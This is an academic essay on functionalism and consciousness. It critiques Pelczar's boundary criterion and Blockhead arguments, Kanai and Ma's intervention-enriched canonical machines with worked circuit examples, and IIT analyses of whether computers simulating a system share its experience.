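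It is a platitude that beliefs cause behaviour, but not that they cause it immediately. A belief about a dental appointment combines with a wish to keep it and leads to a decision, which moves the legs. The leg muscles are a nearer cause of that movement than any part of the brain, and if we relax the requirement that the cause be immediate enough to include the brain's surface, we need a reason to exclude the wiring just behind it. Pelczar sees that an opponent could locate beliefs in the wiring, and answers that the opponent must show why the wiring is necessary. That is a reasonable challenge, but the causal argument still can't establish its conclusion on its own.

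The second argument starts from the idea that brains evolved to think, as lungs evolved to breathe. Genes that build brains spread because of how those brains make bodies behave, and a brain's wiring affects behaviour only by affecting the brain's input-output properties. Natural selection therefore favoured brains primarily for those properties. It also favoured brains primarily for intelligence, memory, planning and other cognitive traits, so Pelczar concludes that the cognitive traits are input-output traits. He sets aside functions such as the control of breathing and body temperature, and expects the most objections to the premise that the brain's primary evolved properties are cognitive.

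That resistance has some basis. Birds evolved both to fly and to flap, but flapping is only one way of flying, and an aeroplane flies without it. If thinking is like flying, then anything that controls a body as well as a brain does is thinking. If it is like flapping, then thinking is the particular way our brains came to control bodies well, and Blockhead can control a body without it. The evolutionary history is the same in either case. Selection also acts only on responses to situations that some ancestor met. Two brains that differ only in their responses to inputs no ancestor received would have been equally fit, even though their complete behaviour differs. So the argument picks out a much smaller set of dispositions than perimetric functionalism requires.

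### Is anything missing from Blockhead?

Much therefore depends on Pelczar's replies to the view that the wiring is necessary. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is static, because everything it will do is written down in advance and only the active entry changes. Pelczar answers, correctly, that the sheet open on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday. He then imagines a demon who, before you were born, wrote down every state your brain could be in, and who now puts your brain into the state on the appropriate page at each moment. You would still have beliefs, but the demon is moving a whole brain, with its neurons in place at every moment. Someone who thinks that beliefs require internal structure can therefore accept that you have beliefs and still deny that the workbook does.

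Another objection is that Blockhead can't reason. If you infer from the rooster's crowing that the sun is about to rise, your conclusion has to depend on your other beliefs. If a stroke happened to give you the same belief, you wouldn't have inferred it. Pelczar argues that Blockhead's input-output states can depend on one another just as ours do. He suggests that someone might count as inferring a conclusion if they would believe it in all nearby possible situations in which they believed the premises. This condition is too weak, because a storm also follows a falling barometer in nearby situations, though the barometer doesn't produce the storm. Blockhead's beliefs could fit together in the same way, because whoever composed the sheets made them fit. To show that the workbook reasons, Pelczar needs a condition that rules out cases like the barometer but that the workbook still meets.

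Pelczar is more persuasive about efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, like Dennett, required intelligence to avoid an exponential explosion of search. With 100 binary digits of input, a method that needs $2^{100}$ steps would take about 40 billion years at a trillion steps per second, whereas one that needs $100^2$ steps would take ten nanoseconds. Pelczar replies that this is a difference in efficiency. Warm-blooded animals use much more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature, but they still regulate it. Our own brains are surely less efficient than they could be, and nobody concludes from this that we don't think.

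Jens Kipper ties intelligence to data compression, and Pelczar gives him a similar answer, that compression only saves resources. This seems to overlook that looking for a short description of many cases is also a way to discover what they have in common. But the boundary criterion can't require compression, because it counts the parity lamp's unlimited table and two-state summary as the same machine.

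A harder case changes the brain but not its input-output properties. Suppose brain region X is in one state whenever you believe some proposition and in another whenever you believe its negation. Surgeons switch X to the other state and at the same moment rewire its connections so that nothing else in your brain changes. It may seem that your belief has changed. Pelczar compares X to a wooden dowel attached to a magnet. Turning the dowel normally generates an electrical field, but only because it spins the magnet, so turning a loosened dowel would generate nothing. In every case observed so far, X and the brain's input-output properties have changed together, so the correlation doesn't show which of them the belief depends on. This is a good reply, but it gives Pelczar no advantage, because the same observations don't favour input-output properties either.

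Pelczar supposes that you might notice the switch by introspection, and says you would be mistaken, like a driver who trusts a temperature gauge that has been disconnected from the engine. But his own theory, perimetric functionalism, implies that you would notice nothing. A belief about your beliefs is also a cognitive property, so it must be an input-output property, and the surgeons have left all of those unchanged. This makes the view consistent, but it also means that introspection could never count against it.

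Pelczar's last case resembles the Chinese Room. Your brain serves as the internal wiring of a larger device, which controls a body like the actor Jackie Chan's and has the same input-output properties as Chan's brain. Pelczar denies that you would learn Chinese as a result. There are two thinkers in this case, one with your beliefs and one with Chan's, and the inner one is badly deceived about which body it has. The theory therefore doesn't imply that your mind changes, but it allows a mind at an inner boundary that no longer touches a body. The part of an ordinary brain inside its outermost layer of cells also has such a boundary, and its input-output properties are nearly the same as those of the whole brain. Pelczar has to explain why there isn't a second, very similar mind there, and another one layer further in.

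### Dancing qualia with a table

To extend his view from beliefs to experience, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's thought experiment about dancing qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) retells the original with a man called Bob. Bob has a silicon copy of his visual cortex with the same functional organisation, and a switch connects either the copy or the original to the rest of his brain. Suppose an apple looks red to Bob with the original and blue with the copy. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the colour he sees will "dance" between red and blue, yet he will report no change, because every signal to the rest of his brain stays the same. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the copy must produce the same experience.

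Pelczar replaces the silicon copy with a workbook. A person called Blocky has a brain exactly like yours, except that a workbook with the same input-output properties does the job of his visual cortex. A switch exchanges his workbook for your cortex. The argument starts from an assumption that Pelczar wants to refute:

1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow Blocky's visual experience to change when the switch flips.
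2. They don't allow his beliefs to change, since the input-output properties of his brain stay the same.
3. So Blocky could believe that his experience was steady while it changed dramatically.
4. But the laws of nature don't allow a sane and sober person to be wrong about that.
5. So his experience does not change. After the switch his brain is physically just like yours was, so his experience must have been like yours all along.

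Pelczar says similar arguments apply to the other senses, and concludes that Blockhead would have the experiences of an ordinary human being. The exchange also requires that you and Blocky have been looking at the same things. Otherwise the workbook might be open at a sheet whose residual behaviour didn't match that of your cortex.

The second step needs more support here than in Chalmers's version, because the silicon copy reproduces the parts of the cortex and the workbook reproduces only its behaviour. Pelczar relies on his causal and evolutionary arguments, which support the step only weakly. A better reason to accept it for Blocky, which also applied to the sound implant, is that the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so any beliefs about vision that form there should stay the same. That reason no longer applies once a workbook has replaced the whole brain, because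 no intact part remains in which the beliefs could form. The argument for Blocky therefore doesn't extend to Blockhead unless we already accept perimetric functionalism about belief.

Van Heuveln and colleagues raise a different objection, that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. They treat Bob with his original cortex and Bob with the silicon one as two physical systems that take turns to speak. One sees red and the other sees blue, but it doesn't follow that either sees red turn into blue. Pelczar's argument doesn't make quite this mistake, because it is about a false belief rather than a missing feeling, but the objection still weakens his fourth step. We are confident that people notice dramatic changes because in ordinary life the same brain deals with what comes before and after. Van Heuveln and colleagues think it plausible that noticing a change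 in what one sees requires recalling how it looked before. If recalling a colour uses whichever visual cortex is connected at the time, the remembered apple will change along with the visible one. Blocky would then be wrong about his experience without being inattentive or irrational.

Another of Chalmers's thought experiments, the fading qualia argument, may serve Pelczar better. Chalmers replaces neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Once he has replaced two neighbouring neurons, he connects their chips directly and removes the converters between them. A defender of the boundary criterion could continue by replacing the two chips with one table, then merging that table with its neighbour's, and so on until a single table replaces the whole visual cortex. Each merger leaves the rest of the brain unchanged. If the final system has no visual experience, then the experience either faded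 gradually, while the person went on describing bright colours, or vanished at one particular merger. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe in his version, where the functional organisation stays the same throughout. The mergers change that organisation, so they may gradually remove what matters, as McDermott's rewriting of Aunt Bertha may have done.

Size also matters more here than it did for Block, who needed only a logical possibility, because Pelczar argues about what the laws of nature allow. One optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre either fires or doesn't at a given moment, a single sheet of Blocky's workbook needs $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ rows, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, far more than the universe could store. The laws of nature then don't allow Blocky to exist, so it is trivially true that they don't allow his experience to change, and we learn nothing from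 the argument about what he would see. Pelczar acknowledges the problem of size and says that artificial neural networks with the input-output properties of a brain but different wiring are more interesting. Replacing Blocky's workbook with such a network would avoid the physical impossibility, but Pelczar would still need to show that Blocky could not be mistaken about what he sees.

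## Adding internal interventions and readouts (June 2026)

Pelczar holds that a brain's wiring matters to its mind only through what happens at the brain's input and output surfaces. Canonical functionalism has much the same consequence, but Kanai and Ma never endorsed the view outright. In June 2026 they published two papers that treat the canonical machine as a special case of what a functionalist should describe.

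They were responding to the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. To answer it, a functionalist has to say what a simulation must share with a brain to share its consciousness. Having the same canonical machine is too weak a standard, because a large enough lookup table meets it too. Theories of consciousness also raise questions that cannot be answered from the canonical machine, because the states of $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ have no parts to disturb. Kanai and Ma ask how disturbing a recurrent loop would change later perception, how disrupting a workspace would change what specialised processes can access, and how altering a system's model of itself would change its confidence.

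The June papers are less of a reversal than they may seem, because Kanai and Ma had already said in May that a theorist who thinks causal integration or responses to intervention matter should build them into the interface or into an enriched canonical structure. They had not constructed that enriched structure or said that consciousness requires it.

### Two criteria

In the other June paper, Ma and Kanai set two conditions that any computational property must meet to be a candidate for what consciousness depends on. The first, which they call system-intrinsic instantiation, is that the property must belong to the system regardless of how an observer names its variables. A property passes this test if it still holds after we rename the variables without changing how the system behaves. Having four distinguishable states passes, but standing for the colour red because an engineer says so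 does not.

The other condition, causal-dynamical organisation under intervention, has two parts. The system's variables must constrain one another, so that changing one alters how the others develop. Interventions on them must also have characteristic effects, which can differ between two mechanisms even when their ordinary outputs match. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, responds reliably to interventions on its temperature, but at this level of description it has only one variable, so there is no mutual constraint. The parity circuit would fail for the same reason, because it has a single memory cell. The version with one bit for the 1s and another for the 0s would also fail, because neither bit affects the other.

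Ma and Kanai present both conditions as necessary, but not as sufficient even together. They expect a theory of consciousness to add others, such as global availability or a recurrent model of the self.

The canonical machine passes the renaming test. Ma and Kanai cite it as an example of a structure that a system's own transitions determine once someone has chosen the interface. However, a lookup table can realise the same canonical machine, and Ma and Kanai hold that such a table fails the condition about interventions. A description can therefore not depend on observers' labels and still leave out the organisation that this condition requires.

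### A network and a table of its answers

Ma and Kanai illustrate the difference with a Hopfield network, a recurrent network whose units settle into one of several stored patterns. For example, such a network could have three units, each either + or −. The units update in turn. Each takes the value of the other two if those two agree, and otherwise stays the same. The network always settles into + + + or − − −. If someone flips one unit of + + +, that unit returns to +. If someone flips two, the network settles into − − −.

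The stable patterns, and the set of starting patterns that lead to each, are facts about the network that don't change when its units are renamed. The network's responses to interventions also show how it is organised, because it corrects small disturbances and moves to another pattern after large ones.

Suppose a table has eight rows, each storing the network's answer to one starting pattern. The table gives the same answers as the network, but if someone changes a sign in a stored answer, so that the row for + + − gives + + − instead of + + +, nothing in the table corrects the error. Ma and Kanai call such a table's response to interventions on its intermediate states "undefined or degenerate". "Undefined" seems too strong, because changing the row has a definite effect, although the network responds differently.

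The contrast also depends on the kind of table. A state table could keep the current pattern in three cells, look up the pattern that follows, write it into the cells and repeat. If someone flipped one cell of + + +, the next lookup would restore it, as the network would. Kanai and Ma say that a table passes if its physical organisation supports the same responses to interventions, and that it is then no longer merely behavioural. Someone who agrees with Block that lookup is too elementary to be thinking may find this too generous, since the state table still only looks things up.

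### The mechanism-enriched structure

The enriched construction still defines a state by its possible futures, but it allows more ways of testing them. It starts with three sets. $\mathcal{A}$ contains the admissible interventions, such as stimulating a part, destroying it, or clamping it (holding it at a fixed value). $\Omega$ contains the ways external inputs may continue. $\mathcal{J}$ contains the admissible readouts, each of which observes one part or several parts together. Which interventions and readouts are admissible is a large question, and for now we take the sets as given.

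If a system starts in state $x$, undergoes intervention $a$ and receives inputs $\omega$, its state after time $t$ is $\Phi_t^{a,\omega}(x)$. The readout $J$ then shows $\eta_J(\Phi_t^{a,\omega}(x))$. The role of state $x$ is the full list of what every readout would show over time:

$$\rho(x)(a, \omega, J) = \big(\eta_J(\Phi_t^{a,\omega}(x))\big)_{t \ge 0}.$$

Two states are equivalent, written $x \sim_{\mathrm{me}} y$, when $\rho(x) = \rho(y)$. The mechanism-enriched structure merges equivalent states, as before:

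$$\mathrm{MCan}(S) = R_S / {\sim_{\mathrm{me}}}.$$

It also keeps a record of what each input and intervention does to the merged states, and of what each readout shows in them.

If we can set only the inputs and read only the output, we get $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ again. The role of $x$ then lists the outputs that appear as each input sequence $w$ arrives. The last output is $b_x(w)$, and the earlier ones are the values of $b_x$ for the shorter sequences that $w$ begins with. So states $x$ and $y$ have the same role exactly when $b_x = b_y$, which is the old equivalence.

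In the four-state parity machine, $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ merges states a and b, which differ only in the parity of the 0s. In the circuit with one bit for the parity of the 1s and another for the parity of the 0s, we can separate a from b by reading the second bit. Setting bits while watching only the lamp doesn't separate them, because the second bit doesn't affect the lamp.

The other circuit for the same four states has one cell for the parity of all digits and one for the parity of the 0s, and its lamp is on when they differ. In this circuit, setting a cell is enough to tell states a and b apart. Both cells hold 0 in state a and 1 in state b, so if we set the second cell to 0, the lamp stays off in state a and comes on in state b. The two circuits have identical state tables, but the enriched structure distinguishes them.

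It can also detect the hub in the small device with a light sensor and a sound sensor. Suppose the sensors have picked up light. Changing the hub's content to "sound" changes the panel and the arm together. In the version without a hub, changing the panel's cell makes the panel report sound while the arm still points to the light.

This last case shows that the definition needs a small change. Kanai and Ma form the quotient from the reachable states but don't say what may be used to reach them. No sequence of inputs makes the panel and the arm disagree, so if only inputs count, the intervention leads to a state outside the structure. $R_S$ should therefore include every state that can be reached by some combination of inputs and admissible interventions.

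### Two registers

Kanai and Ma's own example has two binary registers, $x$ and $y$. At each step a digit $u$ arrives and the registers change according to the rules

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u,$$

where $\oplus$ again stands for XOR. The output is $x$. Each register affects the other, so the example has the mutual constraint that the parity circuits lack. Writing each state as the contents of $x$ and $y$ gives this table:

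| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 0 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Applying the rules twice shows that the output two steps later is the current output XOR the current digit. The device is in effect two alternating parity lamps, one for the first, third and fifth digits and the other for the second, fourth and sixth.

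The system can reach all four states from 00. An input of 1 leads to 01, and from there a 0 leads to 10 and a 1 leads to 11. Each state also has a different residual behaviour. States with different values of $x$ give different outputs at once, and states that differ only in $y$ give different outputs one step later, when $y$ has moved into $x$. $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ therefore already has all four states, and reading the registers cannot split any of them. Here the enrichment adds only a record of what each setting does and what each readout shows. For example, setting $y$ to 0 takes 01 to 00 and 11 to 10, and leaves the other two states unchanged.

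The next table shows the device receiving the digits 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The last two rows show the output if someone sets $y$ to 0 at step 2 only, or clamps $y$ at 0 from step 2 onwards.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit that arrives next | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Register $x$ (the output) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Register $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output if $y$ is set to 0 once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
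| Output if $y$ is clamped at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single setting reverses the outputs at steps 3 and 5, because it disrupts only one of the two interleaved counts. The clamp destroys both counts, so from step 3 on the output is 0 whatever digits arrive.

### Four devices

Kanai and Ma compare four devices that could produce the outputs in this example. The first is a recurrent device with two physical registers, $r_x$ and $r_y$, which it reads and overwrites at every step.

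The unfolded device has a separate pair of nodes for each step, $x_0, y_0, x_1, y_1$ and so on up to $x_T, y_T$. A gate computes each node's value once from the previous pair, and nothing overwrites it. For the digits above, the nodes $y_0$ to $y_5$ would hold 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the successive contents of $r_y$. Kanai and Ma give this device the same canonical machine as the recurrent one, although strictly that requires a chain with no last step.

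The third device is a history table, which needs 63 rows for up to five digits.

The last is a trace player, which stores the outputs for one stream and plays them back. With the outputs from the example, it shows 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 whatever the input. If the second digit were 0 instead of 1, the correct output at step 3 would be 0, but the trace player would still show 1. Its complete behaviour is therefore wrong, so the boundary criterion already excludes it.

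| Device | Correct output | Part that holds $y$ at step 2 | Part that holds $y$ at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | For every stream | Register $r_y$ | Register $r_y$ |
| Unfolded | For every stream up to its horizon | Node $y_2$ | None |
| History table | For every stream up to its last row | None | None |
| Trace player | For one stream | None | None |

According to Kanai and Ma, $\mathrm{MCan}$ separates the recurrent device from the unfolded one because only the recurrent device has a single lasting component that plays the role of $y$. An experimenter can clamp $r_y$ by acting on that one part, but would have to set $y_2$, $y_3$, $y_4$ and all the later $y$ nodes to get the same result in the unfolded device. Kanai and Ma conclude that no structure-preserving one-to-one match exists between the interventions and readouts of the two devices. They say the unfolding argument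 "loses its grip" here because it establishes only that the devices are equivalent at the boundary.

### Matching the settings step by step

The conclusion about the unfolded device depends heavily on the clamp. Kanai and Ma do not consider what happens without it, but the comparison is easy to make.

The interventions they list for the two-register system are settings at a particular time, such as setting $y_t$ to 0 or 1. The list may not be complete, but it does not include the clamp that separates the devices. If we allow only settings of this kind, we can pair each setting of $r_y$ at step $t$ with the same setting of node $y_t$, and each setting of $r_x$ at step $t$ with the same setting of node $x_t$. We can pair the readouts in the same way, reading each node at its own step.

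The paired settings always have the same effects. If we set $y$ to $c$ at step $t$ in both devices, then at the next step both have $x = c$ and $y = x_t \oplus u_t$. From there they follow the same rules with the same contents, so all their later values agree. In the unfolded device, setting node $y_2$ to 0 reverses the outputs at steps 3 and 5, just as setting $r_y$ did.

Neither device has a setting without a counterpart in the other. In the recurrent device, we can set each of two registers to either of two values at each of the six steps from 0 to 5, which makes 24 settings. The unfolded device has twelve nodes with two values each, which also makes 24. Each device therefore has twelve places to intervene, which are register-step pairs in the recurrent device and nodes in the unfolded one. We can leave each place alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ patterns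 of intervention, and each has the same effects in both devices.

This holds beyond the example. In *Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, Boeken and Mooij (2024) note that researchers often model a system that changes in discrete steps by giving every variable a separate copy for each step. Such a model of the recurrent device has the same diagram as the unfolded device. The copies of $y$ represent one register at different times in the recurrent device, but separate pieces of hardware in the unfolded one. Boeken and Mooij also prove that splitting a system's history at chosen times loses no information if the model keeps what happens between those times. They allow interventions at a single time, over an interval, or over the whole history. Clamping $y$ from step 2 to step 5 then means intervening on four copies of $y$, whichever device the diagram describes.

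So in both devices, the same values at the same times affect the same later values. The devices differ in whether the successive values of $y$ belong to one part or to many. To distinguish them, a theorist has to track which values belong to the same part, or allow interventions, such as clamps and lesions, that act on the same part over time.

### Clamps and lesions

A lesion that leaves a part permanently at 0 works like a clamp. In the recurrent device, losing $r_y$ this way stops all later digits from affecting the output. In the unfolded device, losing one $y$ node can at worst reverse every second output from then on.

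There is a principled reason to treat such interventions separately from single settings. In general, a one-off change to a variable inside a system leads only to courses of events already possible under the system's own laws. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction with a model of tumour growth. Shrinking a population of cancer cells by 60 per cent on day 10 sets its growth back by ten days, after which it follows the same curve as before. Changing the maximum volume that a type of cell can reach, by contrast, produces growth that the original system could not have shown.

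The same holds for the two-register device. A single setting puts it into one of four states that inputs could have reached, so $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ already describes whatever it does next. A clamp replaces the rule $y' = x \oplus u$ with $y' = c$. With $y$ clamped at 0, the device stays in state 00 when a 1 arrives. The intact device never does this, so the clamp shows how a modified device would behave.

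The June papers are not entirely consistent about what counts as an intervention. Ma and Kanai define it as setting a variable once and then letting the system develop under its own dynamics, which excludes clamping. Yet they also give focal brain lesions as an example, and Kanai and Ma explicitly include lesions and clamping among the interventions that may be admissible. The recurrent and unfolded devices match step by step under the stated definition, but they differ if lesions and clamping are allowed.

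### What Kanai and Ma could reply

They could insist on the longer list, because neuroscientists learn a great deal from lesions and it would be odd to ignore such evidence about how a system is organised. This seems right, but the lesion shows that the recurrent device reuses the same part. Anyone who thinks experience depends on how a system works now, and not on what it would do if damaged, still needs to explain why reusing a part should matter.

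Another possible reply is that the unfolded device has readouts with no counterpart in the recurrent one. Nothing overwrites its old nodes, so at step 4 someone can still read what $y$ was at step 1, whereas the recurrent device has lost that value. The difference is real, but an engineer could remove it without changing anything about the loop, by making each node go blank once the next pair has used it.

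Kanai and Ma's best reply is probably that a register is a physical thing, not a label. In answering Maudlin's argument about Olympia, which concerned idle machinery, they stress that the recurrent device reads and writes $r_y$ at every step. That alone doesn't distinguish the register from the unfolded device's $y$ nodes, because the unfolded device also writes each node and then uses it to produce later values. But $r_y$ is the same piece of silicon throughout, however we name the variables.

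A variant of the recurrent device causes trouble for this reply as it stands. Suppose the device has two pairs of registers, the first holding $x$ and $y$ at even-numbered steps and the second holding them at odd-numbered steps. It has loops, can run for ever with a fixed number of parts, and has the same canonical machine as before. But no single part plays the role of $y$ at every step, so by the lasting-component test it belongs with the unfolded device. Clamping the first pair's $y$ register at 0 from step 2 fixes the output at 0 on odd-numbered steps but leaves it correct on even-numbered ones, so clamping $y$ completely requires acting on two parts.

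Kanai and Ma could deal with this by dropping the lasting component and asking whether any part can affect its own later contents. In the device with two pairs, changing the first $y$ register at step 2 changes what the device writes into the same register at step 4. In the original recurrent device, changing $r_y$ at step 2 also changes its contents at step 4. In the unfolded device, no gate writes to a node a second time, so a node cannot affect its own later contents. This version needs no clamps or lesions, and it gives the same result for both recurrent devices. We still need to know that the register we read at step 4 is the one we changed at step 2.

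That is easy to establish for a silicon register, but it would be harder for a variable that a computer moves between memory addresses as it runs. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes the general objection that physical facts alone don't settle how to divide a mechanism into states or where to draw its boundaries. The two-register example supports the narrower point that people who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about whether it matters that one part is used repeatedly. Kanai and Ma leave that question open. They expect the lasting component to matter on a theory based on recurrence, but not on a purely behavioural theory.

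### Where single settings are enough

The step-by-step match works for the unfolded device because unfolding preserves every dependence between earlier and later values. It doesn't work for the history table. After four digits, $y$ is the parity of the second and fourth digits, and no part of the table device holds that parity. Suppose the device stores the digits in cells and uses them to find the right row. Flipping the latest stored digit would then change later outputs just as flipping $y$ would. But to set $y$ to 0, an experimenter would first have to work out from the other stored digits what to write in that cell, and no single cell would show the value of $y$. The enriched structure therefore distinguishes this table from the recurrent device without any clamps.

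Setting a single cell can also distinguish a recurrent circuit from a loop-free one. The row of two cells, $a$ and $b$, has a recurrent recoding with cells $p = a \oplus b$ and $q = b$. In the row, setting $b$ never changes what $a$ will hold, because signals travel only from $a$ to $b$. In the recurrent circuit, each cell affects the other's next contents, so changing $q$ changes $p$ one step later.

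No choice of pairings can remove this difference. Setting $q$ to 0 while leaving $p$ alone corresponds, in the row, to setting $b$ to 0 and, if $b$ held a 1, also flipping $a$. To copy the intervention, an experimenter would have to read the cells first and choose what to do based on their contents.

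## How much of the inside should count

The enriched structure compares states by their responses to internal settings and readings, so it depends on which settings and readings a theorist allows. If an experimenter may set only the inputs and read only the outputs, every behavioural duplicate of a system counts as the same machine. Only an exact physical duplicate is certain to count as the same machine if the experimenter may set and read every microscopic variable. Two lamp circuits from the same production line would then count as different machines, because no two pieces of silicon match atom for atom.

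A brain constantly replaces its molecules, so the microscopic standard would also make it a different machine from one week to the next. A usable standard has to require less detail than that but more than input-output behaviour, and theorists can easily choose the level that gives the verdict they want. They can add readings until lookup tables fail, or stop short of the transistors if they are convinced that simulated brains are conscious. Albantakis warns of a similar temptation for supporters of workspace theory, who tend to deny that a tiny network with a workspace is conscious and could get that verdict by requiring a minimum size or living tissue. Albantakis calls such additions unscientific if they explain nothing and serve only to avoid an uncomfortable result.

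### Groupings that the dynamics support

Kanai and Ma begin with partitions, which sort a system's physical states into groups and treat each group as a single state. They call a partition intrinsic if physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another, interventions have lawful effects on the groups, and renaming the variables changes nothing. The groups must differ in what they do, whatever anyone takes them to mean. The partition must also be closed, which means that the present group, the input and the intervention together fix the next group:

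$$\Delta^{a,\omega}(\Pi(x)) = \Pi(\Phi^{a,\omega}(x)).$$

Here $\Pi(x)$ is the group that contains state $x$, $\Phi^{a,\omega}$ is the system's own dynamics under intervention $a$ and input $\omega$, and $\Delta^{a,\omega}$ is the resulting rule for whole groups.

Closure rules out some groupings that look natural. For example, the states of the four-state parity machine can be grouped by whether the number of 1s is odd. This grouping is closed in the circuit with one bit for the 1s and another for the 0s, because setting the first bit determines the group and setting the second doesn't change it. The grouping is not closed in the other circuit, where the first cell holds the parity of all the digits and the second holds the parity of the 0s. States a and b belong to the same group, but setting the second cell to 0 keeps a in that group and moves b to the other one.

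Even so, the circuit with separate bits has two acceptable grains, or levels of detail. Reading both bits gives four states, reading only the lamp gives two, and each partition meets every condition. Kanai and Ma admit that their criteria do not pick out a single scale. They reply that their main result is conditional and does not need one: if two systems share the same intrinsic structure at the grain that matters, and consciousness depends on that structure, they share the same conscious properties. That is correct, but nobody can apply the result without choosing a grain. This circuit has the same structure as a plain parity lamp at the two-state grain but not at the four-state grain.

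Kanai and Ma also allow approximate matches, since real brains are noisy and no two agree exactly. Let $d_{\mathfrak{K}}$ measure how far apart two systems are in their intrinsic structure and $d_Q$ how far apart they are in experience. If experience never changes abruptly with structure, there is some number $L$ for which

$$d_Q \le L\, d_{\mathfrak{K}},$$

so a close enough simulation would have nearly the same experience. This deals with small differences, but to measure $d_{\mathfrak{K}}$ a theorist must already have decided which variables count.

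### Rules for choosing a grain

Ma and Kanai mention several rules that could select a grain from a system's own dynamics. One is effective information, a measure associated with Erik Hoel. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and asks how much the next state reveals about which one was set:

$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state} \mid \text{state set}),$$

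where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The grain with the highest score wins.

Suppose a system has four states. Three of them lead at random to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. If we set the system to each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so their uncertainty is 2 bits. Setting it to any of the first three states leaves $\log_2 3$ bits of uncertainty, and setting it to the fourth leaves none. The average is about 1.19 bits, so the score is about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself and the score rises to 1 bit, so the coarser description is better by this rule.

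The four-state parity machine gives the opposite result. Each digit permutes the machine's states, so its effective information is 2 bits with all four states and 1 bit with two. Choosing the description with more effective information therefore keeps the record of the 0s, which the boundary criterion deletes.

The rule is less impartial than it looks, because it relies on setting the states equally often at whichever grain one is testing. In the first example, suppose the experimenter sets the fourth state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The detailed description then also yields exactly 1 bit, and the advantage of merging disappears. Equal probabilities are a reasonable convention, but the system's dynamics don't require them.

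Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation instead identifies parts by what they contribute to how a mechanism works. *From Maps to Metabolism* argues that computation depends on an observer, using the example of a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 5 volts means "false". But it sorts voltages into the same two kinds under either label, because it responds in the same way to all the voltages within each kind. On Piccinini's account, that sorting is a property of the device itself.

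However, a mechanism can do several things, and each may involve different parts. Ma and Kanai note that a heart is a pump, an endocrine organ and an electrical oscillator. If we described only the parts it uses as a pump, we would leave out much of what it does as a gland. To apply this approach to a brain, we would first need to know which of its activities is relevant to consciousness, which is part of what the theory was supposed to tell us.

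Ma and Kanai accept that scientists must choose a boundary, a set of variables and a set of interventions before any of these rules can select a grain. They argue that this does not make the result arbitrary, because a choice can be shown to be wrong if interventions don't have the predicted effects. But both grains of the parity circuit predict its behaviour correctly, so we cannot choose between them by looking for failed predictions. Ma and Kanai concede that the choice of rule depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

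In September 2026, Chandaria and colleagues published a hierarchy of theories that offers two broad answers to how much of a system's inside should count. Theories at the computational level are about whether two systems run the same algorithm, while theories at the causal level are about whether their parts affect one another in the same way. The division helps locate a disagreement, but it does not settle which level matters. We have to choose between the levels when judging a computer simulation, because it can follow every step of another system's dynamics on hardware that is wired quite differently.

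### A computer that simulates four units

IIT's rule for choosing a grain is the exclusion postulate. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, derive it from the claim that every experience is definite, containing neither more nor less than it does. For example, someone who sees a whole scene does not also have a separate experience of its left half. Under the postulate, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. The search covers different sets of units and different grains, so several small units may form one larger "macro unit" that updates over several short time steps. IIT calls the system with the highest φ a complex. After finding one, the theorist sets its units aside and looks for the next.

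In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to a small stored-program computer and the system it simulates. The simulated system has four binary units, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another directly. The computer has 117 units. Four data registers hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and other registers hold a program that encodes the simulated system's rules. A multiplexer uses the current state to select the next one from stored values, and a clock then lets the data registers change. The computer is in effect a state table whose rows are supplied by the program.

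| | Simulated system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φ of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | One, with a high Φ for its size | 24, each with a Φ of at most 6 |

The simulated system and the computer go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run, yet according to IIT the simulated system is one whole and the computer is a collection of fragments. When Findlay and colleagues had the computer simulate another system with a very different causal structure, the computer's fragments stayed simple and much the same. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even neuron by neuron, without having the person's experience.

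Tononi and Koch expected this result in 2014. They suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many small complexes, because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. Marshall and colleagues later worked through a specific case. They argue that a larger computer with the same architecture would break up in the same way, but leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel wiring of nervous systems, would break up less.

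The computer's data registers hold each simulated state for eight updates, so the computer and its target match only if eight updates count as one step. Findlay and colleagues therefore need this coarser time grain to call the systems functionally equivalent, although in IIT φ determines which grain counts for experience.

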